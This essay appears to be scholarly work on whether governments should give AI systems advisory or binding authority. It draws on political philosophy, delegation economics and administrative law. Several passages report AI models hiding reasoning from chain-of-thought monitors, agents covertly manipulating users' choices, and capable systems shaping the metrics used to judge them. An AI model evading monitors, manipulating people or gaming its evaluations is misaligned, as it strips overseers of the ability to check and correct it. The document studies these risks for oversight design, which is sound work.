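The best reply to these arguments comes from Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate when following its orders helps people act on reasons they already have. The townspeople already have a reason to keep their homes dry. If they would do this better by obeying the system than by deciding for themselves, then on Raz's view they should obey it, even if they don't understand how it works.

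An example shows why Raz's view can favour obeying the system over treating its output as advice. Suppose that over 100 days the system makes the right call on 90 and an official on 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 34 days, and the system will be right on 27 of them. An official who always follows the system will be right on 90 days, while one who tries to be balanced by overriding it in a random half of the disagreements will be right on only 80.

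But someone has to know the 90 and the 70 figures. According to Rost, Raz limited his view to cases in which people can still judge how well the authority performs. They can do this for flood forecasts by comparing them with what happens. It is much harder when the system chooses where to build a prison, because nobody sees how the other site would have turned out. Even a perfect system would fail Raz's test if people couldn't tell that it was doing well.

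Updates make a system's track record harder to use. *Towards Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) points out that developers frequently modify AI systems and that a system may behave quite differently after it has been approved. If the river authority installs a new model every spring, ten years of good forecasts come from ten different models.

Benjamin Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems deserve to be treated as authorities on what is true, but he argues that their output should be one reason among others and should not replace a person's own. His worry is that a good record can make people assume the system has already taken account of everything they know. If it also gives no reasons that they can follow, they end up with a conclusion and nothing to check it against. Lange would have people withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

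- the question lies outside the area in which others have tested the system
- there is evidence of bias or repeated errors
- a person or another AI system of similar reliability disagrees
- the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider

The last of these can increase the number of right calls in the reservoir example. Suppose that on 5 of the 34 days of disagreement the official knows that a river gauge has broken and the system doesn't, and that the official is right on 4 of the 5. Overriding the system on those days alone would raise the total from 90 right calls to 93. The balanced official did worse because he overrode the system at random. An official who overrides it for good reasons can do better than both the system alone and an official who always obeys it.

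Outside those four situations, Lange would have people defer. That is more deference than many defenders of an advisory role would want, and it could leave an official following the system most of the time. His view is also about what to believe. An official could accept the forecast completely and still refuse to release the water because the harm to the farmers seemed worse than the risk to the town. None of Lange's four conditions covers that kind of refusal, which is the kind elected officials are most entitled to make.

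### The right to competent decisions

Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, argues for rule by the knowledgeable on different grounds. He argues that it is unjust to force a high-stakes decision on people if the decision-makers were incompetent or morally unreasonable, or made the decision in an incompetent or morally unreasonable way. He also argues that many voters are ignorant or irrational about politics, and concludes that letting everyone vote is unjust. One of his remedies is an exam for voters.

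Like Estlund, Brennan uses the example of a jury. If jurors ignore the trial and convict anyway, he argues, the defendant has no duty to accept their verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan says this doesn't commit the expert/boss fallacy, because he claims only that incompetent people should not rule, not that experts should. He admits that his exam would fail Estlund's test of acceptability, since reasonable people would disagree about the pass mark and those who passed might share unnoticed biases, but he thinks it would still be less unjust than universal suffrage. Ilya Somin, who shares many of Brennan's worries about voters, argues on The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, that people may not know enough to make such a system work well.

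Brennan's principle is useful for assessing ignored advice because it concerns how people decide, not whether they turn out to be right. A river official who refused the release without opening the forecast wronged the town even if the storm never came. If the official had instead read the forecast, checked the gauges and decided that the farmers' need was greater, the decision may have been competent, even if the town flooded. People who want AI to stay advisory can accept this principle, because it gives citizens a right to officials who take good advice seriously, not a right to have the adviser decide.

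This may not last, because the standard of competence could rise with the technology. Surgeons once had no scans to look at, but a surgeon who operated today without looking at an available scan would be negligent. If AI advice became good enough, refusing it could look incompetent in almost every case. Brennan's principle would then give the system control in practice, even if no one had argued that experts should be bosses.

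### Decisions that a person must make

Zeynep Engin and David Hand would keep certain decisions with people no matter how good AI becomes. They call these decisions the "non-delegable core", and in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) they base their case on democratic legitimacy, not on limits to what AI can do. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defines the core as decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. A person has to take part in making each of these decisions, not just supervise from a distance or review the results later.

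According to this argument, power is legitimate only if a person or human institution answers for it, and others can punish, remove or overrule that person or institution. Even an AI system that keeps perfect records cannot bear responsibility. If an AI system makes the final decision about someone's liberty, that decision therefore lacks legitimacy, even if it is the right one. Like Pettit's argument, this one would apply just as much to a system that was always right.

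One objection is that people wrote the rules the system follows. Engin and colleagues reply that the core consists largely of decisions that rules written in advance cannot settle. They also would not accept a second AI system as a check on the first, because the chain of responsibility would get longer without reaching a person. They concede that a well-designed system may be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They say these qualities improve what the system does but leave open who answers for it.

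The weak point in the case for keeping AI advisory is the claim that a person must take part in each decision. Ministers already answer for thousands of decisions by officials that they never see, so it isn't obvious why they couldn't also answer for decisions made by software. Engin and colleagues say that authorisation is a relationship between human beings, but someone who wants to delegate to AI is unlikely to accept that.

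The core is also very wide. Every tax demand rests on coercive power, so the tax-auditing agent in the United Arab Emirates might fall inside it if the agent can issue demands on its own. Deaths in a flood are irreversible, yet the floodgates may have to open before an official can respond. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in particular fields to later work. They also say that a government fails the public if it refuses to use a capable system that would improve people's lives, which suggests that they don't want the core to cover everything it could.

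Engin and Hand's most useful contribution may be what they call the accountability-capability paradox. The better an AI system performs, the stronger the pressure to delegate to it, and the harder it becomes for anyone to second-guess it. A system can therefore gain real authority while it is still officially advisory. *Towards Adaptive Categories* describes credit-scoring tools that began as support for human reviewers but came to make the decisions in practice, because the reviewers increasingly deferred to them. Engin and Hand want regulators to keep measuring where a system falls between purely advising and deciding independently, and to tighten the rules when it moves toward deciding.

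Engin and colleagues illustrate the pressure with Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review from automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that governments will remove human checks, and it suggests that the pressure to delegate can be strong even when the system is bad. It is poor evidence for the paradox, because the system did not work very well.

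### What to do about ignored advice

A government that keeps its AI systems advisory for these reasons still has to deal with the flooded town. The simplest remedy is to publish the advice when the system gives it, so that officials who ignore it do so in public. But if the public blames officials for refusing good advice and never credits them for refusing bad advice, officials will soon approve every release the system recommends, including the needless ones. The river authority should therefore publish the whole record, including the times when officials were right to refuse.

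A stronger remedy is to require officials to respond to the advice before they depart from it. Lange's four conditions would make a decent form, with one more box for officials who accept the forecast but disagree about what matters. An official who ticked that box would be telling the farmers and the town whose interests came first, and voters could respond. Caputo (2025) warns in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that delegating to AI may undermine legitimacy, and looks for similar rules in administrative law, which already deals with agencies that know more than the legislatures and courts above them.

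Neither remedy helps with time inconsistency, because an official who rejects advice to aim for zero inflation can have a good explanation to publish. People who want AI to stay advisory have to accept this weakness or get the commitment from somewhere else. A central bank run by people can provide it, so the inflation problem is a reason to delegate the decision but not, by itself, a reason to delegate it to AI.

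The third remedy is to build better advisers. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) proposes instructions for an AI system that is "a thoughtful and caring advisor, not a decision-maker". When a decision is unusually important, the system would say so and ask whether the user should slow down, consult more people or consider other options. It would raise harms and benefits to society that the user had missed, and say openly that it was doing so. It could disagree with the user but would still help unless the request broke its rules against causing harm.

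In one of Forethought's scenarios, the head of an AI company has to decide whether to pause development. The safety team wants a pause because it can't rule out that the company's latest model is deceptive, but competitors are not pausing. Forethought's ideal AI adviser says it doesn't know the right answer. It suggests involving the board and outside auditors, and asks what evidence would make the company stop. It also suggests publishing the safety team's findings and, if the company carries on, its full reasons for not pausing. This is much the same as a duty to explain, except that the adviser proposes it and no law requires it.

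In another scenario, the adviser defers even on AI safety. An executive dismisses its case for giving more computing power to a team that works on AI safety, and asks for help justifying a very small share. The adviser says that it disagrees and that many experts take the risks seriously, then helps write an honest justification. Someone who thinks the executive is making a disastrous mistake will find this hard to accept, but an adviser that refused to help whenever it lost the argument would have something close to a veto.

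Forethought compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with its own ideal answers, and found that the models often went straight into detailed analysis and rarely questioned how the user was making the decision. Forethought spent only a couple of days on this, used a few invented cases and judged the answers by its own preferences, and it calls its conclusions very tentative. It didn't test whether people decide better with an adviser that gives the kind of answers it prefers, or whether they ignore such an adviser less.

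A better adviser could also be harder to refuse. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and people chose that option 86 per cent of the time. The figure doesn't show how many would have chosen it anyway, but it is high enough to worry anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. Forethought's instructions forbid manipulation, which helps only if the system follows them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* therefore recommends that AI companies disclose how they ensure that the people who approve reserved decisions can form their own judgement. A river authority could protect its officials' judgement by having them write down what they would do, and why, before they see the system's recommendation.

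## The case for binding authority within a limited mandate

Democracies already let experts make binding decisions that the politicians overseeing them could not make as well. In 1887 the US Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railways because courts and state legislatures could not work out what a reasonable charge was (Caputo, 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) describes the same change in Western Europe over half a century, as unelected bodies took charge of competition policy, telecommunications, utilities and some health and welfare benefits.

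People who favour a limited mandate would treat an AI system as another such body. Its authority would come from the law that set its goal and limits, so Estlund's objection to rule by those who know best would not apply.

Thatcher and Stone Sweet define such a body's "zone of discretion" as the powers politicians have given it minus the means they have kept to steer or reverse it. Politicians make the zone large to bind their successors or small to keep their own options open. An AI system's zone could also grow without any change in the law, because the power to reverse its decisions is of little use to officials who can't tell which ones to reverse.

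### When to delegate, and how

In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that the reason to give an independent body binding authority is credible commitment, which advice can't provide. Expertise is necessary but doesn't justify binding authority by itself, because the body could publish its advice and leave the decision to a politician. Most of government has trouble making credible commitments, so this reason alone would justify handing over far too much. Tucker therefore adds conditions drawn from democratic values. He also thinks unelected bodies already hold too much power.

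Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, a post on an economics blog, reprints the full list from Tucker's book. A legislature should give a policy to an insulated body only after wide public debate, and only if:

- it can specify the goal
- the public's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost
- the government would struggle to commit itself credibly to the policy
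- there is good reason to expect the tools to work, and experts outside the body can judge them
- the body won't have to make big choices about distribution or values, or choices that shift political power
- the legislature can oversee both the body's work and the arrangement as a whole
- society can give the decision-makers enough esteem to keep them tied to the goal

No AI system meets the last condition. A central banker doesn't seek votes but does want a good reputation, which missing the inflation target would damage. An AI system has no reputation to lose in this sense, and although its developer does, the developer also wants to sell software. Training would have to give the system the motivation that professional pride gives a person, and it is hard to check from outside whether it has.

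Tucker wants a legislature that sets several goals in a mandate to rank them strictly, so that the second counts only after the body has met the first. The reservoir mandate to keep the town dry while losing as little water as possible doesn't work under this rule, because if keeping the town dry came first without qualification, the system would leave the reservoir almost empty. A better mandate would tell the system to hold the yearly chance of a flood below, say, 1 in 200, and then to waste as little water as possible. Elected politicians would choose that limit, which would settle much of the argument between the town and the farmers.

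He also wants a committee of equals, serving long, staggered terms, to make the decisions. Its members can argue in public and stop each other from replacing the legislature's goal with their own. Nine copies of one AI model would provide none of this, since they would tend to make the same mistakes. Nine systems from different developers would do better, though they may have learned from much of the same data.

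Politicians may keep a power to override the body, but the law must spell it out and they must use it openly. In an emergency, the body should consult legislators before doing something that is legal but that they never imagined. Tucker thinks the European Central Bank should have done so. An AI system could follow this rule only if it could tell when it was about to do something legislators had never imagined.

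### Which tasks suit politicians

Alesina and Tabellini (2004), in *Bureaucrats or Politicians?*, reach a similar list by starting instead from what each kind of decision-maker wants. Politicians want to win the next election, while officials want to look competent because their careers depend on it.

In their basic model, the result of a policy is

y = θ + a

where θ is the decision-maker's ability and a is effort. Nobody knows θ in advance, and the public sees only y. An official gains a little from every improvement in y, so always has the same reason to work. A politician only has to look better than the average opponent, so extra effort matters only when the race is close. How often it is close depends on σ, which measures how much ability varies from person to person.

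Suppose the disutility of effort a is ½a², and a unit of perceived ability and a term in office are equally valuable. The official then chooses an effort of 1, and the politician chooses about 0.4/σ, where σ measures how much talent varies on the task. When talent hardly varies (σ = 0.2), the politician puts in twice as much effort as the official. When it varies a lot (σ = 2), the politician puts in a fifth as much, because the result will mostly reflect ability anyway. Officials are therefore better suited to technical work, where talent varies more.

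This part of the argument doesn't apply to AI systems, which have neither elections nor careers, but the criteria about the task itself apply much better. According to Alesina and Tabellini, unelected officials do well when someone can describe good performance in advance and the description stays valid, when politicians would sacrifice long-term interests for short-term ones, and when small groups have a lot at stake. Politicians do well when the public's wishes change, or when a good policy has to compensate the losers or fit with other policies. For example, a minister who closes a coal mine can also pay to retrain the miners, but an official in charge only of mines cannot.

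On these criteria, monetary policy suits officials, as do utility regulation and the details of tax law. Foreign policy doesn't, because the public's goals can change overnight, as they did in the United States in September 2001. Nor does the welfare state, because it redistributes so much. (Politicians choosing for themselves would divide the work differently, keeping the tasks that win votes and passing on those that attract blame.)

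The point about small groups has an exception that matters for Albania. Where the legal system is weak and corruption is widespread, Alesina and Tabellini prefer politicians even when special interests have a lot at stake. Albania's prime minister hopes that AI will make public tenders honest. Although an AI system has no use for bribes, the people who configure it could take them, so the exception may still apply.

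### Three mandates

This table covers three jobs that a government might give to an AI system. The first is setting interest rates to keep inflation at 2 per cent. The second is deciding when to release a national stockpile of medicines and masks in a pandemic, and where to send them. The third is deciding whether a company may train a powerful new AI model. The first seven conditions in the table are Tucker's, and the last two come from Alesina and Tabellini. Neither the book nor the paper covers the second and third jobs, so those verdicts are inferences from the criteria.

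| Condition | Interest rates | Pandemic supplies | AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal that outsiders can monitor | Yes | Only after politicians say what to count | No |
| Stable public preferences | Mostly | Not on who comes first | No |
| Commitment problem | Yes | Yes, if hospitals rely on the stockpile | Yes |
| Tools that work | In normal times | Yes | Unproven |
| No big choices about distribution, values or power | Mostly | Only with a fixed formula | No |
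| Legislature can oversee it | Yes | With difficulty | With difficulty |
| Esteem ties the decision-maker to the goal | No | No | No |
| Small groups have a lot at stake | Some | Some | Yes |
| Little need to combine it with other policies | Mostly | No | No |

Setting interest rates is the strongest candidate for binding AI authority, but the mandate should probably cover only the ordinary interest rate. Money and Banking points out that the effects of less conventional tools, such as buying large amounts of financial assets, are harder to predict and may do more to help some people at others' expense. The drawback of such a narrow mandate is that an AI system would improve on a human central bank only by forecasting better.

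A goal that sounds technical can contain a value judgement, as the allocation of pandemic supplies shows. Suppose 1,000 courses of a drug remain. In one region the patients are old, and each course has a 1 in 20 chance of saving a life. In another they are younger, and the chance is 1 in 40. Two systems could both work perfectly and still send the drug to different regions, because they have different goals. A system designed to save the most lives will send everything to the first region, saving 50 people instead of 25. But if the older survivors would live another 10 years and the younger ones another 40, a system designed to save the most years of life will send everything to the second region, saving 1,000 years instead of 500.

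Governments also face a commitment problem. A government may announce that it will divide the stockpile by population, to encourage hospitals to keep their own stocks. But when the pandemic arrives, it will want to send supplies to the hospitals that have run out. Hospitals foresee this and store too little, much as people build on the flood plain in Kydland and Prescott's example. A system bound to the population formula would solve the problem, but only by refusing masks to a hospital whose patients had no part in its bad planning.

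So the legislature would have to write the formula itself and leave the timing and logistics to the system. Pandemics are also rare, so the system would have a short record, but officials could test it on past outbreaks. They would still need a way to coordinate its releases with school closures and travel rules, which ministers would continue to control.

The third mandate fails most of Tucker's conditions, even though the case for commitment is strong. A government might promise to block dangerous models and then relent once a company had spent billions of dollars and foreign rivals were pressing ahead. Companies would lobby hard, which is another reason to keep the decision away from politicians. But there is no agreed level of acceptable risk, and the decision could shift a great deal of wealth and power. If the system blocked a model and nothing bad happened, nobody could tell whether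 it had prevented a disaster or stopped something harmless. The system might also be evaluating its own successor or its developer's main competitor.

A much smaller mandate might meet Tucker's conditions. The legislature could list the safety tests that a company must complete before training a model above a certain size, and the AI system could check whether the company had completed them. Greenblatt and Stastny want AI systems to decide far more than this about AI risk in an emergency, but binding authority over those decisions has the weakest support under Tucker's conditions.

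### What existing law would require

In an earlier paper, Caputo identifies rules of US administrative law that could also govern AI. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must explicitly grant any power over questions of major importance. The agency must record its real reasons, not invent better ones afterwards, and must let the public comment on proposed rules. There may also be some matters that Congress cannot delegate at all. For AI, Caputo suggests these might include critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous systems, unless people closely supervise the work.

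Much of this makes up for what the overseers don't know. A judge who can't tell whether a pollution limit is right can still check whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision. For the AI training mandate, Caputo would consider letting a system research and propose thresholds under clear guidance, though an accountable person might still have to accept or reject them.

Public comment is slow. Caputo's 2026 article describes a revision of the US standard for fine particles in the air that took three years and 700,000 comments to change one number. Nobody could consult the public like that during an outbreak. People would have to comment beforehand on the formula for sharing out supplies, and the system would then apply it without further debate.

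In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) thought American law would let a machine decide. Courts have accepted instructions as vague as acting in the "public interest", and the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking an intelligible principle only a couple of times, all during the New Deal. A machine-learning system needs a much more precise goal, a mathematical one called an objective function, so they concluded that it would easily pass the intelligible-principle test. Their reasoning fits today's language models less well, because an agency can direct these with written instructions as vague as the statute. Courts might accept that, but Tucker would not, since he wants judges to be stricter about vague goals for independent bodies.

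The Supreme Court has been more hostile to laws that give rule-making power to private companies. Coglianese and Lehr argued that the Court would not treat machines the same way, because an algorithm has no interests of its own and works more like a measuring instrument, such as the thermometer an inspector uses to decide how cold to store fish. The comparison is weak for a system that can draft the storage rule itself. The claim that an algorithm has no interests also assumes that its training succeeded and that its developer hasn't biased it.

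Proponents' most important premise is that people can reject the machine's choice, change its goal or "pull the plug". They admit that when decisions come quickly, officials often couldn't do this in time and would have to correct the decisions afterwards. Officials can later grant a permit that was wrongly refused, but they can't put water back in a reservoir.

Caputo's 2026 article explains how the law has developed since then. The Supreme Court declined in 2025 to make the intelligible-principle test stricter, but in 2024 it stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws they apply. Coglianese and Lehr had counted on that deference to protect an agency that adopted AI without clear permission from Congress, so Congress would now be wise to say explicitly what a system may decide. The railway commission ran into this problem in 1897, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never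 given it the power to set rates. Congress had to pass another law in 1906.

On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the court also ended the ninety-year-old rule that let Congress stop the president from dismissing the heads of expert agencies at will. Tucker's design depends on that kind of protection. A president who can dismiss the head of an agency can presumably also get its AI system retrained, which would weaken the commitment.

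Caputo proposes three additions to the law for agencies that use AI:

- a dossier for each system, recording what it is for, how the agency tested it, who is responsible for it and how it has changed
- public notice whenever an update materially changes the results, the reasoning or the groups affected
- more lenient review by courts if the agency has had its system properly audited

The second of these covers the river authority that installs a new model every spring, because an update that opened the gates much more often would count as a change to the rule. The dossier would also have to explain choices such as whether to count lives or years of life. Caputo calls it "value laundering" when officials hide such a choice inside a system and then blame the system for the result. The scheme depends on audits staying cheap as systems become more complex. Otherwise, Caputo says, the scheme will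 just add another layer of paperwork.

Germany is much stricter. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, lets an authority issue a decision entirely by machine only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion or judgement. Under such a rule, a system could renew a licence or apply a fixed formula for masks, but it could not weigh competing reasons, which is almost all that setting interest rates involves. A legislature can always replace discretion with a detailed formula, but deciding more in advance reduces the benefit of having a system that can respond to surprises.

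In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which Rost discusses, Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult a commercial tool that predicts reoffending when they sentence defendants, as long as the judges received warnings about its limits. The tool could inform a sentence but not determine it.

### When overseers can't judge the work

A narrow mandate may not be enough if the system is far more capable than the people who supervise it. Rost imagines a superintelligent system that honestly tries to do a legally limited job. Humans can override it and vote regularly on whether to renew its mandate. Even then, the system has structural problems on four of Rost's six tests.

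| Test | What it asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can people follow and assess its reasons? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can others examine its work, demand answers and impose penalties? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new theory |
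| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government carry on if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost's most useful observation is that the checks fail together. If a central bank is secretive about its reasoning, a legislature can still question its governor and appoint a different one. But if legislators can't judge an AI system's work, they can't evaluate its answers, decide whether it deserves a penalty or mount a serious challenge. Suppose each of three checks misses a bad decision one time in five. All three will miss it one time in 125 if they fail independently, but that could rise to one time in five if they all depend on the same skill.

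The mandate may also expand. If a system handled medical stockpiles well, parliament might add hospital admissions, and then school closures. Each vote would be democratic, but ministers would end up with much less to decide. In a crisis, the system might exceed its powers and do so much good that parliament approved the breach afterwards. Since stockpiles, hospitals and schools affect each other, the mandate has no obvious boundary.

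This is a serious objection to giving a superintelligent system charge of complicated problems. It has less force against the interest-rate mandate, because legislators don't need to follow the system's reasoning to see whether inflation is 2 per cent. Rost himself suggests limiting such systems to areas where people can judge the results, and using several systems that check one another. But he warns that a very capable system could learn to shape the figures used to judge it. A statistics office with no connection to the system should therefore measure inflation. It is harder to see who could independently measure the results of the AI training mandate.

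### Whether an AI system is easier to inspect

One reply to Rost is that overseers have never been able to observe an official's reasoning directly either. A claims examiner who refuses a disability benefit may not know the real reason, and may sincerely give a false one. In a 2026 article, Caputo argues that AI systems could eventually be more transparent than human officials. Auditors can rerun a case with one fact changed. Researchers can study a system's internal workings, though Caputo admits that current methods reveal only a little about large models. A second AI system could also check every decision, whereas human auditors can check only a sample.

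Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that the method misses some misbehaviour and might not remain available.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had difficulty controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which makes it harder for them to hide anything there. The outlook was worse by November, when OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models and some design changes help models reason without writing anything down, and that some kinds of training can give them more control over what they do write. From these imperfect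 measures, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has found something similar. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of leading models before release, many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

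The reply to Rost is therefore strongest where auditors can rerun decisions and compare them with results, and it is getting weaker where they have to rely on the system's written reasoning. Better inspection tools would solve only part of the problem. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people can't see from reasoning they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it, and no inspection method makes the second kind understandable.

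A limited mandate at least allows a government to avoid the most capable systems. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) argues that advances in AI capability must not reduce scrutability, meaning how well outsiders can understand a system. A legislature could use the mandate to require that the agency use only models its auditors can still check, and accept somewhat worse forecasts as a result.

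## Why advice is ignored, and which causes binding authority would cure

Whether a government should give an AI system binding authority depends partly on why its officials ignore the system's advice. For example, river officials who refuse to release water may suspect the system's aims, fear the voters, owe the farmers a favour, be waiting for another authority to act first, or trust their own judgement too much. They may also give the harvest more weight than the system does. Giving the system the decision would stop the refusals in every case, but it would solve the underlying problem only in some.

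### Advice from a biased expert

Suspicion of the adviser is the cause that economists have studied in the most detail. The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In it, an expert who knows the facts reports to a decision-maker who wants a somewhat different decision than the expert does.

Suppose the river authority's adviser is a hydrologist who owns a house by the river. Let 0 stand for no release and 1 for the largest release that any storm could justify. The right release is equally likely to be anywhere in between, and only the hydrologist knows what it is. She always wants to release b more than that. The authority's loss is the square of the error, so an error twice as large is four times as bad. Without advice, the officials would do best to release 0.5 every time, and their average loss would be 1/12, or about 0.083.

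Let b be 0.05. If the officials believed whatever figure she gave them, she would add 0.05 to it. They would learn to subtract 0.05, she would add more, and soon her exact figures would mean nothing. Vaguer reports can still be informative. Suppose she says "small" (below 0.13), "medium" (0.13 to 0.47) or "large" (above 0.47), and the officials release the middle of the range she names, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. When the right release is 0.47, on the border between medium and large, she would like 0.52. That is halfway between 0.30 and 0.73, so she gains nothing by naming the wrong range.

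Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides, derives the general rule. Each grade has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, and N grades fit between 0 and 1 only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.05, four grades would need 1.2, so three is the most she can use. The average loss is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from N grades of equal width, and the second is the extra loss because the widths are unequal. In the example, the two terms add up to 0.016, about a fifth of the loss without advice. Once b reaches 0.25, only one grade fits and her reports convey nothing. These are the smallest losses that advice can achieve. If the officials expect her reports to be meaningless, she has no reason to make them meaningful, and the officials will be right to ignore her.

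If the authority lets the hydrologist decide, she no longer has any reason to hide what she knows. She releases 0.05 too much every time, and the average loss is 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss with advice. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed more generally that delegating to a better-informed expert is better than consulting one, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large compared with the uncertainty. In this example, delegation does better than advice whenever the bias is small enough for advice to convey any information. So the officials can have good reason to distrust the hydrologist's reports and still do better by letting her decide how much to release.

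This works only if officials then let her decisions stand. If she releases 0.55, an official can work out that the right release was 0.50 and will want to correct it. But if she expects that correction, she will go back to disguising what she knows. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the person who holds it worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme, because an expert who faces a veto has to propose what will pass. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to get the benefits of delegation while keeping a human's power to override.

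However, the argument depends on the expert slanting her reports. If the hydrologist told the truth despite wanting a larger release, the officials could follow the true figure and lose nothing, which is better than delegation. Economists call the model "cheap talk" because it assumes no penalty for misleading someone. Misleading people about floods does carry a penalty, because they can compare the forecast with the river. If a developer can train an AI system to report honestly, or if officials can check its reports afterwards, the case for letting it decide is weaker, even if its aims are slightly off. The model supports delegation most strongly where nobody can check the advice, and in those cases people will also find it hard to tell whether the decisions are good.

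### Limits on what the expert may choose

The authority could also let the hydrologist decide within limits. Around 1980, Bengt Holmström started the research on how to set these limits, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano developed it in 1991. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which the best limits are a simple range, and shows that these conditions hold when the expert's preferences are close enough to those of the person in charge.

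The hydrologist errs only upwards, so the range needs a cap but no floor. The best cap is 1 − b. This table compares the average losses for a small bias and a large one.

| Arrangement | b = 0.05 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials decide without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Officials decide after hearing advice | 0.016 | 0.083 |
| Expert decides freely | 0.0025 | 0.09 |
| Expert decides up to the best cap | 0.0023 (cap at 0.95) | 0.054 (cap at 0.7) |

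The cap hardly matters when the hydrologist's bias is small. When the bias is large, the officials learn nothing from her advice, and letting her decide freely is slightly worse than ignoring her. But letting her choose any release up to 0.7 cuts the loss by about a third, because she still uses what she knows when the right release is small, and the cap limits her when it is large. So it may be worth giving a limited mandate to an expert whose advice is worthless. Those who would let the expert decide freely and those who would keep her advisory both seem to overlook this possibility.

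A cap stops helping once the hydrologist's bias, b, reaches 0.5. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) shows that linking two decisions helps even then. Suppose she controls two similar reservoirs, and the authority fixes the total release at 1 but lets her divide it. She would like to release more from both, but with the total fixed, she releases more from the one where the need is greater. The average loss per reservoir is 0.042 however large her bias is, which is lower than the loss under the best cap when b is 0.3. Linking the decisions fails if she cares more about one reservoir than the other, perhaps because her house is below it.

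### When nobody knows the bias

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* that the classic models assume the person in charge knows the expert's bias, which is unrealistic for AI. The officials can look up where a hydrologist lives, but they have no comparable way to learn an AI system's aims.

Suppose an AI system's bias is usually 0.05 but might be 1, in which case it would always release 1 more than it should, and that the gates can open far enough to allow this. The loss in the bad case is then always 1, so full delegation becomes worse than deciding without advice once the chance of the bad case passes about 8 per cent. With a cap at 0.95, the badly biased system releases 0.95 every time, the loss in the bad case falls to 0.29, and the threshold rises to about 29 per cent. Both thresholds extend the arithmetic above and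 don't come from any of the published papers. They also make delegation look slightly better than it is, because officials who keep the decision can usually get some use out of the advice.

Lowering the cap further, from 0.95 to 0.76, reduces the average loss from 0.031 to 0.021 if the chance of the bad case is 10 per cent. Officials who would release 0.5 without advice could cap the system at 0.5 and, in this model, never do worse than they would have done alone. The badly biased system would release 0.5 every time, as they would have, and the mildly biased one would do better whenever the right release was small. This works because the bias is always upwards. If the system might instead hold back too much water, the officials would need a floor as well, and with both the floor and the cap at 0.5, the system could only release 0.5.

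Recent papers disagree about the best shape for the limits, mainly because they assume different kinds of ignorance. *Robust Delegation* (Alonso, Gan and Hu, 2026) considers someone who knows neither the circumstances nor the expert's preferences and wants to do as well as possible in the worst case. It finds that a simple range is always best for a single decision. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the expert always leans the same way and that nobody knows how often each situation will arise. Its best rule allows a default action, forbids anything slightly above it, and then allows a range of larger actions with partly random limits. An expert who wants to depart from the default therefore has to make a big change, which is attractive only when the circumstances justify it. The rule still works if officials know only the largest bias the expert could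 have, but with an AI system they may not know even that. A public authority would also struggle to defend limits set partly at random.

Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2026) considers an AI system that may be working against the people who use it. In the example, the system chooses who should receive a medical treatment that helps some people and harms others. Officials can't check each choice, but they can count treatments, so they fix the share of each group that gets one and let the system pick the patients. They can also limit the information it sees, because data that would help a well-aligned system avoid harming people would help a misaligned one find people to harm. The more officials fear the worst case, the more they should confine the system to groups for which treatment is about as likely to help as to harm. This contradicts the common idea that AI should handle the clear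 cases and people the difficult ones. In clear cases, officials already do well with a simple rule, so they have little to gain from a system that might be misaligned.

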